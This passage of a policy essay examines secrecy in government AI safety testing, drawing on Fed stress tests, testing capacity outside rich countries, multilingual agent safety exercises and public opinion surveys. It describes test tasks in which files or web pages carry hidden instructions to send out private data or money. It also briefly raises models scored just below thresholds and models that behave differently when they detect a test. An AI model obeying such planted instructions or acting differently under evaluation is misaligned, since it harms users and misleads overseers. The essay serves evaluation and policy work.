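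Finally, if government officials learn of a dangerous ability before anyone else, they have time to protect hospitals, power grids and their own networks. A column on the news site Semafor argues that this head start could be strategically valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence. Announcing the discovery would give adversaries the same knowledge. Secrecy less clearly serves the public when a government wants to use a newly found flaw against others, because the flaw also stays unfixed in everyone else's software.

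Some of these reasons for secrecy expire sooner than others. A flaw is of little use to attackers once everyone has repaired it, and a 30-day head start requires only 30 days of secrecy. Test questions need to stay secret for as long as testers reuse them.

### Going through the items

| Item | Best reason for secrecy | What secrecy costs | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Knowing first, if the definition would reveal a classified test | Developers cannot tell whether the rules apply to them | Publish the definition |
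| Threshold | Contamination, since a developer could train a model to finish just below it | The public cannot judge how much risk officials accept | Publish the level of risk; the exact pass mark may stay secret |
| Testers' names | None of the four, though staff may need protection | Nobody can spot conflicts of interest or missing expertise | Name the organisations |
| Methods | Help to attackers; trade secrets | A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak effort | Publish the time, access and general approach |
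| Test questions | Contamination; help to attackers | Faulty questions survive | Withhold them, but publish harmless samples |
| Raw outputs | Help to attackers; trade secrets | Nobody can check the scoring | Let a few independent people read them |
| Summary result | Knowing first; help to attackers until a repair is ready | People do not know what risk they are running | Publish, after a fixed delay if necessary |
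| Reasons for the decision | Few, apart from details they quote from other items | People affected cannot tell whether to accept the decision | Publish without those details |

Publishing a definition of covered models based on computing power, for example, would not help an attacker. If the definition depends on a classified score, officials can still publish the subjects they test. Publishing this information would most help the smaller and open-source developers that were largely left out of the White House's preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

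Officials can split a threshold into a level of risk, such as "the model gives an amateur substantial help in breaking into company networks", and a pass mark, such as "30 tasks out of 50". The public can debate the level of risk, but the pass mark means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. Keeping the pass mark secret makes it harder to aim for a score just below it, but also lets officials change it after they have seen the score. They could guard against suspicion that they had done so by lodging a dated copy with a court before the test starts.

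The name of the organisation that ran a test matters more than the names of the individual testers. Readers will treat a result differently if they know that an investor in the developer ran the test, but they do not need to know which employees carried it out. Testers who work with weapons information may have good reason to stay anonymous.

Methods are harder to divide into what can be published and what should stay secret. METR published its access period and other terms for Claude Opus 5.5, which seem unlikely to help an attacker. But a criminal could reuse the exact instructions and tools that raised the score from 20 to 31 in the invented hacking test. A summary could mention that testers spent a week on elicitation and gave the model better tools, without including the tools.

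Secret questions still need checking, since they may be as faulty as the ones in SWE-bench Pro. An institute could retire some questions each year and publish the harmless ones, so outsiders could at least judge its past work. Somebody independent has to read the raw outputs and the original hazardous questions.

A developer can usually publish a summary result as soon as safeguards are ready. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give its maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair it before they publish. A similar delay would suit an AI test that uncovered a serious weakness. A developer can also explain why it released a model, for example because new filters stopped nearly all attacks in testing, without describing how the attacks worked.

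### Is there much to hide?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for narrow restrictions on disclosure in its criticism of the unpublished White House framework. It accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, but sees no justification for hiding relatively safe information, such as the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. In Cato's view, a government evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. Secrecy also invites suspicion of favouritism, whether officials approve a model or block it. And it leaves unclear whether a developer that makes a false safety claim is still liable for the harm if the government approves the model anyway.

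Even a secret test might lead a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before release, so Cato goes too far in concluding that a framework like this is worse than none. But a fix nobody hears about doesn't increase public trust, the benefit Cato cares about most.

Like Cato, Semafor's column argues that secrecy does little for public confidence, and it points out that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret methods. But it doubts that the government is concealing much, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which people could fly but did not yet know how to make safe. Private companies know more about AI safety than officials do, and hardly anyone expects a test to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review is mainly a way for the government to see what is coming.

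Immature testing methods are a poor reason for secrecy, because publishing a crude procedure reveals little and outside experts could probably improve it a good deal. Semafor may well be right that the science is immature, and a framework of only seven pages fits its account. But that account is hard to reconcile with the government's later claim that disclosure could gravely damage national security. The early warning is a better argument for secrecy, though it supports withholding what officials learn about a particular model and has little bearing on withholding the rules they follow.

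### Making a secret accountable

Some policies stop working when a government makes them public, but citizens cannot hold a government to account for policies they don't know about. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government can remain accountable for a secret if its decision to keep the secret is public and open to challenge. A city can announce that it inspects restaurants without warning, explain why and let voters object, while keeping the inspection dates secret.

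A government that followed Thompson would publish a list of what it withholds about AI tests, with the reason for each item, the official responsible, the date the secrecy ends and a way to appeal. The index of withheld records that Protect Democracy obtained in October 2026 is a partial version of such a list, but the government produced it only after a lawsuit.

Immanuel Kant had proposed a less demanding test, under which a policy is unjust if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hypothetical test like this might leave room for actual secrecy, since officials need only imagine the public's reaction. They may well assume it would be favorable. Thompson's condition is harder to satisfy because it gives real people the chance to object.

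Announcing that a result is secret can sometimes hint at what it is. If an institute publishes most of its results but withholds one "for security reasons", attackers will take an interest in that model. The institute can avoid this by setting a rule in advance, such as publishing every result after 60 days, good or bad, so that no one can infer anything about a particular model from the delay.

### The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

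American banks and their regulators have argued for years about how much of the annual stress test to publish. In the test, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how the largest banks would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the results have helped to set how much capital each bank must hold against losses, through a requirement called the "stress capital buffer". According to a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, this buffer equals the fall in a bank's main capital ratio during the test, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of its risk-weighted assets. For example, if a bank's ratio fell from 12% to 9% and its dividends came to 0.5%, its buffer would be 3.5%, or $35 billion if it had $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets.

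Starting with the first test in 2009, the Fed published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results, according to a speech on its website (Federal Reserve, 2025). Many analysts had warned that publishing individual banks' losses would be destabilising. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019), disclosure instead won the confidence of the public and the markets. The Fed was judging its own programme, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of openness in a document that defended keeping some information secret.

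The Fed was withholding the full models, the equations that estimate a particular bank's losses in a recession. It feared that banks would use them to improve their results without becoming any safer. If many banks bought the same assets for which the models projected low losses, one shock could hurt them all. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and so overlook the same risks, a danger the Fed called "model monoculture". As a compromise, it published some important equations and its estimated losses on hypothetical loans. Some commenters asked it to give banks further details privately, but it refused because its practice was to tell banks nothing about the test that it did not also tell the public. In 2026, by contrast, the White House let three large AI developers comment on a draft framework that the public has never seen.

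Opponents of full disclosure pointed to the failure of an earlier stress test, which the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight had run for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, write that the test was "fully disclosed" and "failed spectacularly". But the regulator had left its model unchanged while the stress-test rule was in force, and its house-price scenario was too mild. Neither fault is evidence that the companies gamed the test, though disclosure may have made the model harder to update.

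#### The lawsuit and the new rules

Five business groups, led by the Bank Policy Institute (2024), sued the Fed on 24 December 2024. According to American Banker's *Banks sue Fed over stress tests*, the Fed had announced changes the day before to try to avoid a lawsuit. The groups supported stress testing but complained that the Fed was setting binding requirements through a kind of "secret law" that nobody could read or comment on. In response to the worry about gaming, they argued that supervisors could watch for it, and that if a bank could raise its score without becoming safer, the model had a weakness that outside experts could help to fix. The groups' members included the tested banks, which stood to gain from lower requirements, but that interest has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

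The two sides agreed to pause the case in May 2025, according to Law360's *Bank Policy Institute et al v. Board of Governors*. That October the Fed proposed to publish almost everything about the models, including their equations, coefficients and known limitations. The public would be able to comment each year on the scenario and on any material change to a model. Roughly, a change would be material if it moved one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that the proposal could encourage a monoculture, or delay changes while risks built up where the test was lenient, but they expected it to bring better models and more accountability. Governor Stephen Miran supported the proposal because the stress test had never faced the scrutiny that publication would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish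 full stress test models*.

Governor Michael Barr voted against it. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and ignore whatever lowered them, making the models more lenient over time. Three of the revised models would already have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in recent tests, or about $115 billion. The staff expected little overall change in requirements because another revised model largely offset this effect, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He also objected that the Fed was publishing the models, which it could not later take back, before asking whether publication was a good idea.

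In February 2026 the Fed kept the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 while it continued the overhaul (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, took this as a sign that the test was already stagnating. The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely followed the 2025 proposals. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results. It expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). The business groups dropped their suit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

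The banks therefore got most of what they wanted. It is too early to know whether Barr was right, because the final rules set the models for the 2027 test and any gaming or stagnation may take years to appear.

#### How far the comparison goes

If the Fed published its stress-test model, a bank might be able to look safer than it is, but the model would not directly help a criminal. Some AI test records could, so the case for withholding them is stronger than any the Fed could make. Publishing the questions also does more damage to an AI test. Reading a stress-test scenario in advance doesn't change the bad loans a bank already has, but a model trained on the test questions may repeat the answers.

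The case for secrecy is weaker for AI than for banks in another respect. The Fed hid its models from the banks it tested, but AI developers write most of their own tests and already know what they would need to game them. Keeping those tests secret hides them only from the public, competitors and independent experts. The worry about gaming applies mainly to tests that governments and outside evaluators run. Even before the new rules, the public could also find out which banks the Fed had tested and how each one did, while the American review of AI models offers the public no similar information.

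The lawsuit would also be hard to copy. The business groups relied on the claim that stress tests produce requirements with the force of law, while the federal AI framework is formally voluntary. A developer could argue that the threat of export controls makes the framework binding in practice, but would first have to persuade a court of that.

### Access for researchers and legislators

Some test records that are unsuitable for publication can still be shared beyond the developer and the testers. The EU's AI Office already receives confidential reports, and a government could also let selected researchers or legislators read test records under supervision. In the invented hacking test, such a reader might discover that the model scored 29 only because somebody had swapped two tasks after the first attempt. The reader could report the swap and the narrow margin without describing the tasks.

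Researchers can judge whether the test questions work and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. But researchers are unelected, and those who hope for more access from the same developer have a reason to be lenient. Legislators have the authority to demand answers and change the law, but most have little time or technical knowledge, and one who learns of a problem in a classified briefing may not be free to tell voters. A legislative committee could avoid some of these difficulties by appointing its own security-cleared researchers and publishing their conclusions.

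The value of those conclusions would depend on the terms of access. The developer under review should not choose the readers. Officials could remove hazardous details from a report but should not be able to soften its conclusions, and the readers should be free to list anything they requested but did not receive. Without such a list, "independent experts reviewed the tests" could mean that they only read a summary briefly.

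Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Two or three people in a secure room may be enough to review the most dangerous outputs, while a larger group could read the methods and scores. None of the readers should have a competing product that they could improve with what they learn.

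## Countries that cannot test models themselves

Supervised access to test records helps only in countries whose governments have such records. Most governments have no testing institute and no agreement with a developer. When hospitals, banks and schools in their countries start using a frontier model, these governments know only what the developer and a few foreign institutes have chosen to publish about it.

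These countries depend on others in four ways. They lack access to models before release, and they lack the money, specialist staff and computing power to test them. The tests that others run may have little relevance to their languages and local uses of AI. These countries also have little say in which risks anyone tests for. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Britain, for example, has the best-funded institute of its kind but still went without an important American model in September 2026.

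### Who has an institute, and what testing costs

The closest thing to an official list of testing institutes is the membership of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

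If all 27 EU states count, the network covers 35 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. The list is only a rough guide to who has an institute, because some members take part through another government office, as the EU does through its AI Office. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and Chinese research organisations formed an association for similar work a month later, but neither country is a member. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides Britain with similar organisations. The network's list would give nine, even with the EU counted as a country.

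Budgets vary as much as membership. AISI has roughly $80 million a year, eight times as much as CAISSI, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story. The British government's autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary that does not give the period the money covers. The same Budget set up a biosecurity programme that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a rich government therefore relies partly on contributions from the companies whose models it examines.

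Much of the money goes on tests that do not last. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the test. A country with one small team could hardly build a new test after each new model.

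Computing power is even more concentrated than money. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's February 2026 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a study that places 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips in the United States and 15% in China. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. Testing a closed model over the internet does not require such a data centre, because the model runs on the developer's machines. But Dias notes that such testing can cost thousands of dollars, and large tests often use other models to write the questions or mark the answers. A health ministry could probably afford this, but a university laboratory in a poor country might not be able to.

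### Britain's loss of early access

A government that funds a testing institute may still have nothing to test, because developers have to supply the models. AISI has no legal power to require them to.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, and AISI did not get it beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. In the same weeks, AISI did test another American company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before release.

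Three weeks later the problem seemed to spread. Anthropic and OpenAI launched models on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Its sources traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices being sued over the secret review framework. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, a senior US official defended the arrangement, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

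The evidence for this request comes from unnamed people, so it is weaker than the evidence about Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. If the official was right about the policy, that policy might also explain Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. But British officials quoted by the Financial Times blamed a protectionist shift among the companies themselves, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The official's account could also fit the early test of GPT-6 Astra, if American agencies had finished with that model first.

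On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to secure it. By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models that the minister did not name, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report, but AISI's wait for Mythos 5.1 had begun more than three weeks before that.

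Access has since worked at least once. In early December OpenAI said that AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. When reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

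Britain recovered its position with a large budget, a king's help, three years of joint work with the companies and a close alliance with Washington. A government with none of these would have had a weaker case. It might also have been harmed without knowing it when Britain lost its position, because countries that rely on AISI's published findings learn nothing from a test AISI could not run.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could end AISI's reliance on goodwill. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force the American government to allow the export. In June, the American government used export controls to cut off Anthropic's models worldwide. A developer could also skip a small market, which is a more serious threat to Kenya than to Britain or the European Union.

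### What happens to a test in another language

Testers work mostly in English, though Dias notes that fewer than one person in five speaks it, and two of the largest groups of ChatGPT users outside the United States are in India and Brazil. The international network has tried to find out how much this matters. In its second joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, Singapore's institute ran safety tests in ten languages, and participants compared an AI model's marking of the answers with human marking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the aim as a common approach to such tests.

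The third exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of network members from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States belongs to the network but was not among them. Britain led one part of the exercise, on cyber abilities, and Singapore led the other, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

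The testers prepared 156 tasks in each language. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A third group was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk. Two unnamed models acted as agents, and two others judged the results. People who knew the languages well then marked everything themselves.

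The larger agent, whose developer keeps its weights private, passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one, which anyone can download, passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. Together they passed about 40% of tasks in English, compared with roughly 35% across all the languages. The larger agent accounted for this advantage, and in some kinds of task the pass rate was lower in English.

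The models were unreliable in English too, so these results do not show that models are safe in English and dangerous in every other language. A low pass rate does not measure danger alone, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool wrongly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156), or about 4 percentage points, so a small gap between two languages could easily be chance. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language once, and they warn that faulty translation sometimes broke the tools.

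Language had a clearer effect on the language of the agents' replies and on the AI judges' marking. One agent almost always answered in the language of the task, while the other did so only about half the time in Telugu. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. A country that tries to save money by letting a model mark its tests may therefore get the least reliable marking in the languages that most need checking.

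Testers do not need a developer's permission for this kind of work once a model is on sale. *IndicSafe* (2026) put 6,000 prompts in 12 Indic languages to each of ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, through ordinary paid connections. The researchers saw only the answers. Such independent testing takes time, though, and when the study appeared in March, several of its models, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, already had successors.

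Translating a test also does not add topics that the original left out. A widely used test of social bias covers age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation, but not caste. Dias describes the work Indian evaluators had to do to adapt it before they could test a model. They checked the English question templates by hand, changed some, added others, and had people confirm that the new ones made sense in India. They then translated the questions into seven Indian languages, had people check the translations, and added new scoring measures.

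### Harms that frontier tests leave out

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses it on people. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. Her model risks include deception and help with biological weapons. Her deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans, a welfare system that allows no appeal, and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause these harms, because they depend on where it is deployed, which the tests do not examine.

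Orembo also thinks that safety rules rely on institutions that not every country has. A transparency report has some effect in a country with working courts, a data protection authority and journalists who read it, but it may change nothing in a country without them.

She calls the frontier risks legitimate, and they matter to Africa as well. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals can be used against one in Nairobi, which may have fewer people to repair the damage. Several of her examples are also poor arguments for changing what AISI tests. A credit-scoring system may be a fairly simple program that no frontier developer built, and testing a model won't create a right of appeal, so those cases need a regulator or a court. Medical translation is a better example. According to Orembo, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that machine translation had turned antibiotics into insecticides,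 a fault that someone could have found by testing in the right language.

Existing institutes follow the priorities of the governments that fund them. When British ministers took social bias off AISI's list, countries that relied on AISI's work lost those tests too, without any say in the decision. Other governments would have drawn up different lists. Dias reports concern in Southeast Asia about criminal gangs that use AI for scams, and in Pacific island states about AI's effect on the environment and control over indigenous languages and data. Her 20 interviews were with people who assess AI systems in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, so they are a good source on practical obstacles but don't show what the public in those regions wants. One obstacle she lists is fear of diplomatic backlash, which may make a government hesitate to publish a bad result about a powerful country's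 leading company.

Orembo recounts that a delegate from Pakistan complained at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said there that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. The safety session was about making national rules compatible and left little room to discuss which harms the rules should cover. Britain wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. The African Union has a seat in the G20, but most countries have no seat of their own.

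### An invented health ministry

In an invented example, a health ministry wants to buy an AI assistant for its village clinics. Staff will describe a patient's symptoms and ask what to do. According to the developer's system card, 97% of the assistant's answers to medical questions were safe, and the underlying model stayed below every threshold for dangerous abilities. All the medical questions in the test were in English, but only a tenth of the clinics' questions will be.

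The ministry has nobody who could repeat the tests for dangerous abilities, and it can reasonably rely on foreign testers for those. But it can check the medical figure itself. It pays for a trial account, writes 200 typical questions and has them translated into the national language and a minority language. Doctors who speak each language mark the answers.

| Language (invented) | Questions a day | Safe answers, of 200 | Unsafe answers to expect a day |
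|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 194 | 30 |
| National language | 6,000 | 182 | 540 |
| Minority language | 3,000 | 150 | 750 |
| All | 10,000 | | 1,320 |

If the ministry had applied the English figure to everyone, it would have expected 300 unsafe answers a day. The real number would be more than four times as high, and over half of them would go to speakers of the minority language, who ask less than a third of the questions. The result for that language has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which is far too small to make the result acceptable.

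If two doctors each spend five minutes on every answer, marking all 600 takes only 100 hours in total. The joint exercise suggests that using an AI model to do the marking instead would work worst in the languages where the ministry most needs a reliable result.

The ministry can now buy the assistant for English and the national language only, or require a nurse to confirm any advice about doses. It can also require in the contract that the developer announce each change of model and pay to rerun the 200 questions. As a customer, it has some power to insist on these terms, more than it would have as a government asking for early access. It still cannot find out how the developer chose its thresholds, or whether the assistant behaves differently when it detects a test. The trial covers only whether the advice is safe, so the ministry will need a different kind of check for problems such as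 clinics losing power every afternoon or patients being unable to complain about a wrong diagnosis.

### Borrowing another country's tests

Poor countries already rely on foreign testing for medicines. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a prequalification scheme in which it assesses the data a manufacturer submits, inspects the factory and lists the products that meet its standards. UN agencies and other large buyers use the list. Under a related procedure, national regulators can read WHO's confidential reports with the manufacturer's consent. They can then make their own decision without repeating most of the work, usually with a target of 90 days.

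Something similar could work for testing dangerous abilities. A model is the same set of numbers in London and Lusaka, so a careful test of whether it can break into computer networks is informative in both places. The medical scheme also allows for local conditions. A tablet that lasts two years in a cool climate may spoil sooner in a hot and humid one, so WHO considers how the product keeps in those conditions. An AI scheme could treat languages the same way, with a shared core of tests and extra evidence for the places where people will use the model.

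But manufacturers apply to WHO because large buyers insist on it, and no comparably influential buyer demands independent tests of AI models for poor countries. AISI will not call any model safe, whereas WHO can say that a product meets its standard. An AI model can also have a successor within weeks, while a medicine may stay the same for decades. Foreign regulators can read WHO's reports, but AISI, CAISI and the EU's AI Office show outsiders only some of what they know, or nothing. A government that can read only a summary can adopt another country's conclusion but cannot judge how good the testing was.

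The tester must also be accountable. Buchanan and Keohane would want the countries that rely on a shared institution to be able to challenge it, including over whom it serves, but AISI is accountable to British ministers.

### Regional institutes, open tools and a seat at the table

Orembo proposes a safety institute for the whole of Africa, working through the African Union, because she thinks it unrealistic to build a sophisticated testing body in each of the continent's 54 countries. She wants civil society groups to take part because they often hear about harms before officials do. If every country contributed $200,000 a year, the institute would have an annual budget of $10.8 million, slightly more than CAISSI's. It could write a set of medical questions once and pay speakers of each language to translate them and mark the answers.

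Such an institute would improve capacity and relevance more than access. Developers might pay more attention to a body that represented a whole continent, but the American policy that reportedly held up Britain's testers would apply to it too. Agreement could also be slow, because member states would have to settle where to put the institute, who pays when a government misses its contributions and which of perhaps 2,000 languages to test first.

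Free software can lower the cost of starting. AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Singapore used its own toolkit, Moonshot, for the joint exercise. With such tools, a new team need not write software to send questions and record scores, but it must still find the questions, people to mark the answers and money for access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard, partly because this would give British firms an advantage and AISI a lasting role in shaping the field. Countries that adopt it may save money but become more dependent on British ideas of what a good test is, although they can change the code because it is open.

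Members of the network have some influence over testing methods. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation, and made sure Kiswahili was one of the languages. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on best practice, which countries outside it had less chance to shape. But membership does not entitle a country to test an unreleased model, as Britain found while it was coordinating the network. Kenya also still lacks the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems, in Orembo's view. Giving more countries seats without more money would do little to build that capacity.

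The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership of these bodies but the least contact with models. The General Assembly created the panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess existing research, and it runs no tests itself. According to Orembo, its preliminary report found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, and that systems are least predictable in settings with few resources. Such findings can prompt institutes that do run tests to consider a neglected harm. But the panel can summarise only what others have studied, so it depends on countries like Kenya and India to produce the evidence.

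### Would more testers help?

There is a good case against encouraging every country to test. Few people can build a realistic cyber exercise or judge whether a model's advice on viruses would work. If 50 governments hired them separately, each country's institute would probably be too weak to find anything the best ones had missed. Developers' staff would spend their time supervising outside testers, and every extra copy of a secret question or an unreleased model could leak. A model might also pass in one country and fail in the next because the testers had different thresholds, or because one team spent a week trying to draw out its abilities and another spent an afternoon. Companies would face dozens of sets of paperwork, which large ones can handle more easily than small ones, and might release their products late or not at all in poorer countries.

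For tests of dangerous abilities, most of this is right. A country with $1 million to spend would learn little by repeating AISI's cyber work. Some repetition is still useful because a second team may notice a fault in the first team's test. Outside specialists, for example, found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Having at least one strong institute outside the United States also protects against an American decision to stop publishing. But these are reasons to have a few good institutes whose findings others can read, rather than one in every country.

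The objection is much weaker against local tests. A health ministry that checks an assistant in its own languages doesn't duplicate earlier tests if those were all in English. The ministry needs doctors and translators, who are scarce in many countries but are not the people AISI is trying to hire. The joint exercise shows how to avoid most of the waste. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other members translated the tasks and marked the answers in languages they knew.

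Common standards can also be too narrow. Orembo warns that countries may coordinate around an incomplete definition of safety and so all repeat the same omissions. Countries could agree on how to report a result, including the languages tested, the time spent and the scoring method, without adopting a common list of harms. A ministry in Nairobi could then use a result from Singapore and see that nobody had tested the model in Kiswahili.

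## What the public thinks, and whether disclosure changes it

Surveys show strong public support for testing AI models before release, but little about whether people know that such testing already happens. It is also uncertain whether publishing more about the tests would make people more willing to accept a release decision, because someone who understands the tests could still object to the decision.

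### What people know

Most Americans think they know something about AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) surveyed 3,152 US adults in June 2026 for *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). Of these, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025. People elsewhere may be less confident. The University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used.

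These are people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI in general. Awareness of particular uses can be much lower. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Of these, 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% had heard of AI systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

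No major survey of 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what people know about pre-deployment testing. The closest evidence is a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults from December 2025, reported in *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), which asked for opinions of various institutions. AISI had the highest share of respondents with no opinion, at 54%, compared with 26% for independent regulators in general. Stone concludes that the public hardly knows the institute exists. That is plausible, but some of the 54% may have heard of AISI without forming a view of it. Some of the other 46% may also have given an opinion without having heard of it. In a well-known American experiment from the 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented.

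*AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the American advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI), missed a chance to measure what voters knew about AI testing. The pollsters told 1,007 likely voters that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test advanced models before release, then asked whether they supported this, but not whether they had already known. They also described an executive order on safety reviews as something officials were "considering", eight days after President Trump had signed one.

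A better survey would ask factual questions, such as whether an American developer needs government permission to release a model, and would correct for guessing. Suppose 20% of people know the answer to a yes-or-no question and everyone else guesses at random. Half of the other 80% would guess correctly, so 60% would give the right answer even though only 20% knew it.

### What people want

More Americans want independent experts to test AI than want the government or the companies to do it. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a nationally representative survey by Gallup and SCSP from 2025. It asked who should test AI systems for safety before release and let respondents choose more than one answer. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and the companies by 37%. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules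 for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred speed.

Support for publishing test results is also high. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, in which 89% favoured requiring companies "to publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The same proportion supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

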